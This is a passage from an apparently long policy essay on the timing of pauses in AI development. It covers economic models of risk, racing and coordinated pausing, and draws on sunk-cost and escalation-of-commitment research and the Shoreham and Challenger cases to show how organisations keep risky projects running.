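| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

At a yearly risk of 2%, the cost is at least 12% of consumption, and society should not use the AI at all in any of the three cases. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up", so the table shows only how sensitive the answer is to the assumed risk.

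When γ is 2 or more, there is a limit to how good consumption can make life. If γ is 2 and death counts as zero, infinite consumption would make life only one-sixth better than it is today. A single gamble for infinite wealth would then be worth taking only if the chance of extinction were at most 14%.

This simple model favours AI by assuming that the economy doesn't grow without it. Suppose instead that consumption would grow by 2% a year without AI, and that society discounts future welfare by 2% a year. With γ at 1 and a yearly risk of 1%, the best period of use falls from 40 years to 10. With γ at 2, society should not use the AI.

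A pause can change that second answer, but only if it is long enough. If each year of pausing cut the yearly risk by about a tenth, the AI would remain too dangerous to use for about six years and would then become worth using. A planner who considered only pauses of one or two years would see no benefit and might wrongly conclude that pausing was pointless.

Jones finds an exception to this caution. If AI also helps people live longer, the gain is measured in years of life, as the loss is, and it does not shrink as people become richer. Large risks can then be worth taking even when γ is high.

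### Longer lives and a late pause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, builds his argument on that exception. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities, and he supposes that it could cure ageing. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, average remaining life would rise from about 40 years to about 1,400. Launching now, with a probability *x* that everyone dies immediately, then raises life expectancy if

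(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97%. The cutoff depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended remaining life only to 60 years, the cutoff would be 33%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When people can also wait for safety research, Bostrom's formula for the best delay is almost the same as the simple timing rule. The only difference is that it allows for the small chance of dying each year after a successful launch. It gives these delays:

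| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

Other assumptions change these figures, but the pattern stays much the same. With a starting risk of 50% that falls 10% a year, discounting future years of life by 3% lengthens the delay from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the delay drops to 6.7 years.

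Safety progress is unlikely to be steady, however. Bostrom expects it to be fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help them. He assumes a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly, then pause for a few months to a few years before launching it fully.

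He also considers a developer that doesn't know how dangerous its system is and can test it during the pause. Each test fails with a probability equal to the true risk, so systems with a 10% and a 20% risk will both usually pass. Even so, a developer that launches after repeated passes and waits after repeated failures does better than one that fixes its launch date in advance.

The argument for moving quickly towards that late pause counts only people alive today. Bostrom states this limit in his subtitle and leaves future generations for later work. The limit greatly affects the answer, because the 2.5% background hazard consists mostly of individual deaths from age and illness, which do not threaten humanity's survival. Someone who cares mainly about that survival would count only dangers that could end it. If those dangers came to 0.1% a year, the timing rule with a 50% starting risk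 would give a wait of 23 years when *g* is 0.2, and about 118 years when *g* is 0.02. For people alive today, the same rule gave 7.5 years and no wait, respectively.

People alive today may also want humanity to continue after they die, and counting only their own remaining years leaves that out. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives and suggests that it roughly cancels out, because people who would wait for their grandchildren's sake might hurry for their parents'. His argument does not address the loss of everyone who would have lived later.

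Bostrom notes that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of people who die. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years. The go/no-go calculation would count this as an improvement because the average would be 56 years, but few people would accept such a launch. Better medicine could also weaken the case for haste. Bostrom accepts that a wait of 50 years might make sense if treatments developed without superintelligence greatly slowed ageing.

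He does not recommend a particular policy and lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and make people less willing to pause later, push development towards less careful countries, or become permanent. Computing power might also build up during the pause and cause a sudden jump afterwards. He sees fewer of these dangers when a leading developer pauses alone and gives up some of its lead, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts the leader's current advantage at only a few months.

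### When nobody knows how fast safety will improve

All these delays depend on the rate of safety progress, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what a regulator can promise without knowing that rate. The adaptive speed limit protects society when a developer knows more than its regulator, but here neither knows the rate.

The regulator wants to commit to a risk ceiling, which limits the hazard of catastrophe in any month, and a development deadline, which limits how late each advance in capability may arrive. The deadline is meant to keep a rival from overtaking the developer. If safety research is productive, a short delay is enough to keep the risk under the ceiling. If it is unproductive, staying under the ceiling may require a delay long enough to miss the deadline.

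In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months at full speed to progress from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost everything. The regulator can allow up to 12 months of delay, for a total of 30. Without any safety research, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving would take 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, so the work would take at least 17 months. If the true productivity were below 57% of the assumed figure, the work would take more than 30 months, and no policy could meet both the hazard ceiling and the limit on delay.

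A policy that Gan calls "learn-then-replay" comes fairly close to that limit:

1. For 12 months, the developer spends all its computing power on safety research and does not advance its models.
2. It then follows its original 18-month development path, a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by this time, so the same work takes 12.5% of the total instead of 50%.
3. The remaining 87.5% goes to safety research until development is complete.

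This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed figure. At exactly 69%, the risk of catastrophe over the whole period is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed with the assumed productivity. The policy gives up an average of 13% of the value of services to customers over five years, but the interruption is severe because customers get nothing for the first two and a half years.

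Better evidence about productivity reduces the loss from the policy. If a regulator could rule out productivity below the assumed figure, it could let the developer spend only 7.5 months learning and keep serving some customers after that. The five-year loss would fall to 4.1%, with a catastrophe risk of 8% at the assumed productivity.

These figures depend on judgments rather than measurements. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% risk and the 12-month deadline from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group also judges that limits on risk, with outside assessors, could reduce the 75% to about 40%. To get the assumed productivity, Gan treats those limits as a 12-month pause at the start and works out how productive safety research would have to be to produce that reduction. Other forecasts of the overall danger are much lower. Gan cites one group's estimate of 25% for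 an AI takeover by 2100, and medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers.

The ceiling allows a hazard of about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. If the hazard stayed at that level for all 30 months, the total risk of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly more than at full speed. The 8% figure is much lower because the hazard in the simulation stays far below the ceiling for most of the period.

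Gan's policy puts learning first, while Bostrom prefers a late pause. The best timing depends on how long safety research stays useful. If research on early models fully protects later ones, a 12-month pause does the most good at the start. If half of that protection fades as models improve, and research becomes three times as productive, the best time to begin is about nine months in. Waiting until then lowers the final risk only from 30% to 27%, and the hazard would still exceed the ceiling.

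Slowing down can be harmful if safety research achieves nothing. In one of Gan's comparisons, a limit on computing power for capability research delays completion by a year. When safety research is unproductive, the limit raises the risk of catastrophe by about five percentage points, because the developer spends longer operating each dangerous model.

### Racing towards a shared disaster

Gan represents the rival only by a deadline. If developers respond to one another, each may launch a system that all of them would rather nobody launched. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two competitors deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and, if the system is safe, wins a prize *V*. If it is unsafe, both competitors suffer a loss *D*. With π as the probability that the system is safe, and nothing for second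 place, their expected payoffs are

leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − π)*D*.

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a competitor compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large the catastrophe would be.

Suppose the prize is 100, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, deployment costs 10, and each competitor would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. The leader, who deploys first, expects to lose 130, while the follower expects to lose 200. Each would therefore rather deploy than let the other do so, although both would be better off if neither did. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens the "suicide region". The range widens as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

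The same reasoning suggests that a warning shot, a limited disaster that reveals the danger, would not stop the race. If it convinced both competitors that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 2,000, the leader would expect to lose 330 and the follower 400, so leading would still be better by 70.

A warning shot could even speed up the race if each competitor trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose each thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. Leading is then better by 170 when a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, and by 270 when it means a loss of 2,000. Tan sees this reasoning in Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier, among others.

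These results depend on strong assumptions, most importantly that if one competitor holds back, the other will deploy anyway. If both could hold back, each would get zero, which is better than losing 130. Tan acknowledges that a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a more hopeful result by modelling the choice before a race begins. In that study, mutual restraint can be stable if the loss from a catastrophe is greater than the advantage of being first.

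The loss also cancels out only if the system is equally safe no matter who deploys it or when. Suppose the rival would deploy a year later if the other competitor held back, and by then safety research had raised the chance of success from 80% to 90%. The follower would then expect to lose 100 instead of 200, and following would be better than leading. A warning shot could also deter deployment if it showed that the system was unlikely to work safely. With a prize of 100 and a cost of 10, neither competitor would want to lead if the chance of success were below 10%.

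Tan's main remedy is to make the leader bear a loss that the follower doesn't. A developer would have to deposit money before deploying, and would forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. In the two-player model, the leader's incentives match society's when this private liability is twice the loss that a catastrophe would cause each competitor. In the example, the liability would be 2,000.

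No company could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, as Tan accepts, but a smaller deposit would still discourage some unsafe launches. The formula also doesn't quite match the proposal. In the formula, the developer loses the deposit only if its system proves unsafe, but under the proposal it loses the deposit for any uncertified deployment, even a harmless one.

Sharing the prize would reduce competitive pressure, because losing the race would matter less. In the example, the follower would have to receive about 49% of the prize for the leader's incentives to match society's. Sharing that much would be hard to arrange between companies and harder between rival governments.

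Checking on rivals' progress could also help for a time, because a leader that knows its competitor is years behind can wait without losing its lead. But Tan warns that the same information might provoke a lagging competitor into deploying an unsafe system just before the leader finishes.

### Pausing together

A joint pause would attack Tan's main assumption directly, because a developer that held back could expect its rivals to do the same. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, propose a way to organise one:

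1. Developers or outside evaluators test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops work on that model and similar ones.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work.
4. Researchers investigate the danger and add safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds.

The pause would also cover releasing similar models and publishing related research. Developers would restrict access to similar models already in use, but could not do so for models whose weights they had published.

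Alaga and Schuett describe four ways pausing could work. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, make an agreement among themselves, or hire the same auditor, which would tell all of them when one model failed its tests. Governments could also require the tests and pauses by law. They also cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

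Agreeing on what counts as failure is much harder. Alaga and Schuett want a high threshold because a pause across the industry is very disruptive, but they also want to avoid missing a dangerous model. They don't specify the threshold or which other models are similar enough to pause.

False alarms are a greater problem for a joint pause than for a single developer, because a single false alarm stops everyone. Suppose five developers each test an acceptable model every quarter, and the test wrongly fails 1% of such models. If the errors are independent, the chance of a needless pause is about 5% each quarter and 45% over three years. With the committee's earlier test, which 40% of acceptable models fail, the chance would be 92% in the first quarter. Developers could repeat a failed test before pausing, but that would not help if they didn't know how a dangerous model would behave on it.

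Enforcement is also weak. Alaga and Schuett's scheme relies on goodwill by default, and a developer could avoid a pause by not running the tests or not reporting a failure. Protecting whistleblowers and giving an auditor the right to inspect documents would make this harder. An agreement between competitors to stop work might also break antitrust law, which is one reason to have an independent auditor relay the results.

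A legal requirement would make penalties possible, but a national law wouldn't bind developers abroad. Bostrom suggests that if the United States and China were in a close race, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI data centres were idle. He also warns that such agreements could encourage secret programmes, or lead to conflict if one country accused another of cheating.

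## What experiments show about sunk costs and unclear feedback

The models of waiting, learning and racing assume that people follow the best plan they can find. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested this assumption by giving people a project that is going badly and seeing whether they put more money into it.

### Investing again after a loss

Barry Staw, who studied decisions in organisations, published the first of these experiments in 1976. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) reports that business students who felt responsible for a losing investment put more money into the same option than students whose first investment had succeeded. Staw proposed that people invest again to justify their original decision. His experiment started the research on escalation of commitment.

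Arkes and Blumer looked more directly at money already spent. They asked students to imagine running an airline that was developing a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90% complete, a rival began selling a faster and more economical plane that radar couldn't detect either. Of 48 students asked whether to spend the last 10% of the $10 million budget, 41 said yes. Another 60 students read that the company had spent nothing and could use its last $1 million to build such a plane. Only 10 said yes.

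Sunk cost may not explain the whole difference. For $1 million, the first group would get a $10 million plane, while the second would get a $1 million plane. Arkes and Blumer therefore asked 60 more students whether to spend $10 million on a new plane, and again only 10 said yes. The planes now matched, but this group would have to spend ten times as much as the first. Neither comparison kept both the plane and the remaining cost the same, so some students may have continued because finishing was cheap.

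In one experiment, 61 students imagined that they had paid $100 for one ski trip and $50 for another on the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy the cheaper trip more. Thirty-three of them still chose the $100 trip.

Arkes and Blumer also ran an experiment with real purchases. The first 60 people to buy season tickets at a university theatre paid either the full price of $15 or a randomly chosen discount price. The researchers left out six people who had bought tickets as couples, then counted how many tickets the others used:

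| Price paid | People | Tickets used, first five plays | Tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

People who paid full price used more tickets in the first half of the season, which fits a sunk-cost effect. But the first-half differences were significant only on one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in one direction. Price had no significant effect over the whole season, and people who had paid $8 used slightly more tickets than people who had paid $13. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, a critical essay on this research, quotes a later paper by Friedman and colleagues, who knew of no replication.

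Arkes and Blumer suggest that people dislike stopping because it would mean admitting they had wasted money. They also draw on prospect theory, in which a further loss hurts less when someone has already lost a lot. A person who has lost $9 million may therefore risk another $1 million for a small chance of recovering it all.

### Failed replications and real money

Later experiments have cast doubt on how general these effects are. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tried to replicate Staw's result with 365 participants and found no escalation. Participants put more money into the projects that looked more promising.

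The sunk cost effect can reverse when real money is at stake. In *Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2022), participants made a first investment and then decided whether to pay more to continue. The larger the first investment, the less likely they were to continue. In hypothetical scenarios, the same researchers found the usual effect. One of their explanations for the reversal is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Loss aversion is part of prospect theory, which Arkes and Blumer had used to explain the opposite result, so the theory alone doesn't predict whether past spending will make a committee more or less likely to continue.

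Two field studies in Africa also found that people who had paid for a mosquito net used it no more than people who had received one free, according to *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* In one of the studies, the same households did show the usual sunk-cost effect when they answered hypothetical questions.

The hypothetical questions may not all measure the same thing, either. *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* (2025) describes two experiments in which 395 people answered sets of the standard stories. If the stories measured a single tendency, someone who favoured sunk costs in one would usually favour them in others. On a measure of this consistency where 0.7 to 0.8 is acceptable, the first set of stories scored 0.57 and the second scored lower. Answers about the ski trip and the airline were almost uncorrelated.

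The first set has a flaw, because it included the version of the airline story in which the company has spent nothing. Answers to that version measure how much people like the plane, not how they respond to past spending. But the second set used the version with money already spent and did no better. Sunk costs could still affect the average answer to every story, but a company couldn't rely on a few such questions to choose directors who would resist escalation.

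Reviews that pool many experiments find that, on average, sunk costs make people more inclined to continue. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 98 effect sizes from research published between 1976 and 2013. The average effect was about half a standard deviation. If responses follow a bell curve, a typical person with a high sunk cost was more inclined to continue than about 69% of people with a low one. The effect averaged 0.44 standard deviations for decisions about unfinished projects and 0.58 for decisions about using something already bought, but this difference could be due to chance.

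The results varied far more between studies than chance would explain. Studies that found no effect may also have gone unpublished. Roth and colleagues calculate that it would take 148 such studies to bring the average effect down to 0.2. Fewer would be enough if some of the unpublished studies had found a reverse effect, as Negrini and colleagues later did.

Past spending is also only one possible cause of escalation. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) reviews the many causes researchers had proposed over more than 35 years, including the wish to protect one's image and a lack of information. Lack of information may be the most relevant cause for a committee with ambiguous evidence.

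### Persisting because the feedback is unclear

Bowen (1987), in *Dilemmas Within Decisions to Recommit Resources to a Course of Action*, questioned whether participants in the early experiments were making a mistake. He argued that the projects in those experiments may not have truly failed. A bad result shows that a project has lost money, but it may not show whether the next investment will too. Psychologists call such feedback "equivocal", and it is one kind of ambiguous evidence. Someone who receives it faces a dilemma, and continuing could be a reasonable response.

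Staw argues that people invest again to justify themselves, so a clear failure should make them invest more, because they have more to justify. But if Bowen is right that they invest again because they can't tell how the project is going, a clear failure should make them stop.

Bowen tested his account on 208 students with an investment task. He varied how predictable the feedback was, whether students had standards for judging it, how committed they were to the investment, and whether they invested as individuals or for an institution. Students who found the feedback equivocal reinvested more, while those who found it clearly negative stopped. Having a standard also reduced reinvestment when students thought the results fell below it.

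The experiment had 14 versions of the task, with only about 15 students per version. The result also depends partly on how students perceived the feedback. A student who already wanted to continue might have described bad news as unclear for that reason.

A computer model supports part of Bowen's argument. *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon* (Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, 1988) simulated repeated funding decisions and produced what looked like escalation without any decision errors.

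*Hyteresis and Uncertainty* (Bragger, Bragger and colleagues, 1998) changed the feedback itself instead of relying on how people perceived it. Participants ran a simulated marketing venture that was losing money. Half saw results that varied little from round to round, and half saw results that varied much more. Those who saw the more variable results took longer to quit, invested more often and spent more in total.

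A simple calculation shows why some extra delay makes sense. Suppose a venture loses an average of $10 a round, and that individual results vary around this average with a standard deviation of σ dollars. The average loss will typically stand two standard errors away from zero, a common threshold for clear evidence, after

*n* = (2σ/10)² rounds.

If σ is $10, this takes four rounds, with an expected loss of $40. If σ is $40, it takes 64 rounds, with an expected loss of $640. Noisier results justify more rounds, but more rounds also cost more. Someone who stands to gain only $100 from a successful venture shouldn't spend $640 finding out whether it works.

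Bragger and colleagues connect their result to Dixit's work on hysteresis, in which uncertainty makes it sensible to delay quitting. The experiment shows that people respond to uncertainty in the direction Dixit's theory predicts. To show that they also wait for the right length of time, researchers would have to compare each person's choices with the best plan given the same evidence.

In *The Effects of Feedback Equivocality On Escalation of Commitment*, Hantula and Bragger (1999) tested how people respond to clear bad news after a period of unclear news. Participants had several chances to spend money on marketing a software product. In the first phase, some received highly equivocal feedback and others received clearer feedback. In the second phase, everyone received negative feedback. Those who had first received equivocal feedback increased their spending, while the others did not.

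One possible explanation is that people who see mixed results learn to expect a recovery after every bad one. After two years of mixed safety reviews, an AI committee might likewise treat a clearly worrying result as one more fluctuation. That would be reasonable if the result came from the same noisy test as the earlier ones, but a mistake if it came from a much better test.

Hantula and Bragger also gave half of the participants in each group a standard for judging the first-phase feedback. Those with a standard escalated less, in line with Bowen's result. The experimenters supplied that standard, though, whereas a developer that writes its own could choose an easy one.

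In the 1998 experiment, half the participants could pay for more information about their investment. They quit sooner and spent less than those who couldn't. *When Success Breeds Failure* (Bragger, Hantula and colleagues, 2003) again found that people who could buy information invested less. Within that group, those who bought information more often also quit sooner. This last pattern is weaker evidence that information helps, because frequent buyers may have been more cautious to begin with.

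An AI committee whose tests can't tell safe programmes from dangerous ones would not benefit in the same way. Ordering another study could even prolong the programme if members agree to continue until the study is finished.

Some participants in the 2003 experiment had taken part in a more profitable investment scenario six weeks earlier. That experience led them to invest more when they later faced failure, and they put more into the failing venture than they had put into the successful one. Past success could reasonably make someone more hopeful about a new venture, but it is harder to see why participants would invest more in the failing one. AI developers have also had many successes, including repeated gains from training larger models, but those gains are weak evidence about whether the next model will be safe.

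The experiments are good evidence that unclear feedback prolongs investment, although Bragger and Hantula worked on three of the four. Staw could still be right about some of the motives. Mixed evidence makes it easier for people to believe what they want to, so a wish to justify the first decision might matter most when feedback is unclear. In the airline experiments, students who read that the project was 90% complete gave it a 41% chance of financial success on average, compared with 34% among those who read that the company had spent nothing. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether optimism led students to spend or resulted from their decision to spend.

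### When past spending is a reason to continue

A sunk cost often comes with a good reason to continue, most obviously that less remains to be spent.

Suppose a $4 prize is in one of ten closed boxes, and opening each box costs $1. Finding the prize would cost $5.50 on average, so nobody should start. But if someone has already opened four empty boxes, finding the prize in the remaining six will cost another $3.50 on average, so they should continue even though starting was a mistake.

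Past spending can also be a reason to stop. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of being possible and, if it is possible, a 20% chance of succeeding each year. After five years without success, the probability that it is possible has dropped to about 25%, so the chance of success in the next year has dropped from 10% to about 5%.

*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes McAfee and colleagues on the general rule. In their model, past investment is irrelevant only if the chance of success stays exactly constant as spending continues. A developer that has paid for most of a training run may be like the person with six boxes left. One that has spent five years on a safety method without a result may be closer to the second example.

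Many experiments don't separate the effect of money already spent from the effect of being close to completion. Roth and colleagues describe a study by Garland in which people became steadily more willing to fund a project as it used up more of its budget. But projects that have used more of their budget are usually also closer to completion. In several experiments cited in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, closeness to completion mattered more than the money spent.

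Baliga and Ely, whom the essay also cites, suggest that people may respect an earlier decision because they have forgotten some of the information behind it. This could apply to a committee whose members have changed. Their predecessors may have had good but unrecorded reasons for starting a programme, although those reasons may no longer hold.

People may also persist to protect their reputation. Umphres (2020) studied this in four experiments and a replication, with 2,754 American adults. Participants rated decision-makers who added resources to an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident than those who stopped. When there had been no earlier investment, the pattern reversed. The results also held when real money was at stake.

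A manager who expects to be judged this way may help their own reputation by continuing, even if the company loses money. The same could be true of an AI company's chief executive, but some of the losses from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company.

### From students to boards and AI laboratories

Most of this evidence comes from students or online participants making quick decisions about small or imaginary sums. Boards have more experience and more at stake, but the research gives no simple reason to expect them to escalate less.

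Training in economics seems to help little. Roth and colleagues found no significant reduction in the sunk-cost effect among people familiar with economic decisions. Experience with the kind of project involved might help more. In one study they describe, people who knew the decision context showed no sunk-cost effect. In another, bank employees trained in economic decisions still showed the effect, but they were asked about a holiday they had paid for, not a loan. For unfinished projects, the effect was somewhat smaller among non-students than among students, but the difference could be due to chance.

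The evidence on realism is also mixed. Negrini and colleagues found that real money reversed the effect, but in the pooled results on unfinished projects, the effect was larger in surveys and field studies than in experiments with imaginary scenarios. It was also larger when a long time passed between the first decision and the next. If this holds for boards, three months between reviews would not free members from the influence of past spending.

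*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes a review by Wang and Keil of 20 sunk-cost experiments. The review found a large average effect, and a stronger one for information technology projects, the closest in subject to AI development, than for others. This may be partly because software projects are often hard to judge from the outside before they are finished.

*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (1989) describes an attempt to apply advice from student experiments in a working organisation. The results conditionally supported having someone other than the original decision-maker make the later decisions, but did not support reducing the risk of project failure as a way to limit escalation. Perhaps only some findings from students, therefore, apply to organisations. A board also has to deal with colleagues, shareholders and office politics, which the student participants did not.

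The kind of loss matters even more than the kind of participant. In the marketing experiments, the harm was lost money, which appeared in the feedback. Noise could hide the loss for a while, but a participant who kept watching would eventually see it. An AI developer can see its revenue every quarter, but not a small chance of catastrophe. The experiments are therefore a better guide to how long a developer will keep funding an unprofitable product than to how long it will keep running a profitable but dangerous one. In the second case, the feedback could be clear and positive every quarter, so the directors would have no failure to justify.

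## How organisations come to continue without deciding to

An organisation can keep a programme running for years without anyone choosing to continue it. In their 2004 business strategy paper *What Is Not a Real Option*, Adner and Levinthal ask whether a drug company that starts a research project on Monday makes a conscious choice on Tuesday to carry on. Presumably, the work usually continues because nothing has interrupted it.

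The experiments on escalation usually ask one person to make one choice. In a company, different people may propose a programme, run it, pay for it and review it. The programme can outlast the reasons for starting it even if each of them acts rationally.

### Shoreham, 1966 to 1989

In April 1966, the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), an electricity company in New York State, announced that it would build a nuclear power plant at Shoreham. Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, put the first estimate at $75 million, while News 12's *Power of the People* gives roughly $65 million. *Crazy Facts About the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant*, an article on a local website, supplies most of the later steps:

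| Stage | Cost | Expected opening |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 announcement | $65–75 million | 1973 |
| Enlargement from 540 to 820 megawatts | $217 million | 1975 |
| 1979 | $1.5 billion | 1981 |
| Abandonment | Over $5 billion | None |

US consumer prices in 1989 were a little under four times their 1966 level, and the enlarged plant had about 50% more capacity. Together, those changes would have raised $75 million to only about $440 million.

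Staw, who ran the first escalation experiment, turned to cases like this one because experiments with students could not show how a whole organisation behaves. He and Ross sorted the causes of escalation into groups, which Rice (2010) describes in detail in *Escalation of Commitment Behaviour*. Project forces are objective features of the work, such as high shutdown costs or a payoff that arrives years after the spending. Psychological forces include the wish to justify an earlier decision. Social forces include the pressure on leaders to look consistent once their reputations depend on a project. Structural forces arise when departments, contracts and budgets come to depend on the project.

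Different forces are thought to drive a project at different stages. A project begins because it looks profitable, and psychological forces matter most after the first disappointments. According to *Escalation in major projects* (Winch, 2013), Ross and Staw concluded from an earlier case that social and structural forces grow stronger later, as the loss from cancelling increases.

Shoreham's dates loosely fit this sequence. At the start, nuclear power looked so promising that LILCO planned up to 11 plants on Long Island. By 1979, Shoreham's price was at least 20 times the first estimate, and the accident at Three Mile Island had strengthened public opposition. In 1983, Suffolk County decided that it could not safely evacuate the area around the plant. LILCO finished building anyway and tested the reactor at low power. In 1988 it still owed $2.5 billion for construction, according to Time,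 so any decision about the plant would also affect the company's finances.

LILCO may also have had a sensible reason to finish the plant. Many people believed that a completed plant would get its licence despite local opposition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*. If so, finishing it was the best chance of recovering the money. We can't tell from the dates and costs alone whether LILCO continued for this reason or to save face.

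Ross and Staw found support for their model at Shoreham. Rice is more cautious, noting that the case did not fit the model entirely and that the order in which the forces apply may be impossible to predict. Another study Rice describes gives better evidence for the psychological part of the model. Staw and colleagues followed bad bank loans and found that banks stopped extending a loan when the manager who had approved it left.

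The move to close Shoreham came from outside LILCO. In 1986, New York's legislature created the Long Island Power Authority, which could buy LILCO's assets and close the plant, according to the New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant*. Governor Mario Cuomo then set a deadline of midnight on May 25, 1988, and the state prepared a $7.8 billion bid for the whole company. About an hour and a half after the deadline, the state and LILCO announced that the state would buy the plant for $1.

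In return, the state guaranteed LILCO rate increases of at least 5% a year for at least three years, and possibly for ten. Compounded, that is a rise of at least about 16% over three years, or 63% over ten. The company could afford to stop because its customers would pay part of its debt.

Costs can overrun because promoters misled their funders, rather than because an organisation drifted. Winch discusses research by Flyvbjerg and colleagues on 258 transport projects, which went over budget by an average of 28%. The researchers argue that honest errors would have produced overestimates as well as underestimates, so the promoters must have understated the costs deliberately. On that view, only the funders escalated their commitment, because the promoters already expected the higher costs. Winch thinks deception and escalation work together, because funders release money in stages and promoters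 have to persuade them again each time.

Rice reports Ross and Staw's observation that an organisation with several projects may keep a failing one going indefinitely by offsetting its losses with profits elsewhere.

### Challenger and the moving standard

The bad news at Shoreham was visible and expensive, whereas each warning in NASA's space shuttle programme came with a successful flight.

On January 28, 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped. Engineers had known about O-ring damage for years. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how they came to accept this damage, a process she called the "normalisation of deviance".

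Vaughan describes the cycle in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*. After the first damage, engineers ran tests, thought they knew the cause and accepted the risk. The next launches went well, but then the damage returned. Each time, a second O-ring kept the gas in. NASA waived its requirements for the seals, which made a small amount of erosion acceptable. Later damage looked like a slight departure from the new standard instead of a large departure from the old one.

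The burden of proof shifted as well. Engineers warned before Challenger's last launch that the weather was too cold. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that they did not have enough data to persuade managers that flying was unsafe. If managers had required proof that flying was safe, the same lack of data would have stopped the launch.

Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan's conclusion that nobody was playing "Russian roulette", because engineering analysis and later successes had convinced people that it was safe to fly. The waivers that investigators had taken for recklessness were a formal NASA procedure. In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, Vaughan says more generally that behaviour outsiders see as deviant can become normal to insiders.

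The successes were weak evidence of safety, though. Shuttles had completed 24 missions before Challenger's last flight, and by the rule of three, that record is compatible with losing a shuttle on up to about 12% of flights. The erosion was evidence of danger, since the designers had never meant the seals to erode.

Critics object that Vaughan's account makes the disaster sound less avoidable than it was. NASA's managers could have stopped flying until they had a safer joint, and the flight records already contained strong clues. The presidential commission pointed to one in its 1986 report on the accident. All four launches with O-rings at 63°F or colder had heat damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or warmer. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage is well under 1%.

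The discussion before the launch had compared only the flights with damage, which hid this pattern. Vaughan's theory can explain part of that failure, because people who see erosion as normal have less reason to look for its cause. But the evidence was less ambiguous than it seemed. An AI committee that calls its evidence mixed should check whether anyone has analysed all of it, including the tests that went well.

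Researchers study Shoreham and Challenger because both ended badly. Many organisations tolerate overruns or faulty parts without disaster, so these cases can show how drift happens but not how often.

### Projects that cannot fail

NASA had a standard that it could move, but Adner and Levinthal describe projects in which no result would count as failure. They compare a company's project with an option to buy a share. The option has a visible market price and expires on a known date, and the investor can't improve the share. A company developing a technology can't see what the technology is worth, can always work on it further, and usually faces no deadline.

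Adner and Levinthal borrow an argument from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a test can disprove a hypothesis but never prove it. For a project, the reverse is true, because one success proves that a technology can work, while a missed target shows only that it did not work in that form, with that much time and money. A longer effort might succeed, or customers in another market might want the technology. They call this the "impossibility of proving failure".

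Managers at different levels may also have different reasons to continue, as Adner and Levinthal point out. An executive with 20 projects can treat each as an option and let some expire, but for the manager of one project, its end could mean the end of a career. At one technology company Adner and Levinthal spoke to, staff used the name "death row" for projects that the company had formally marked for closure but kept reprieving.

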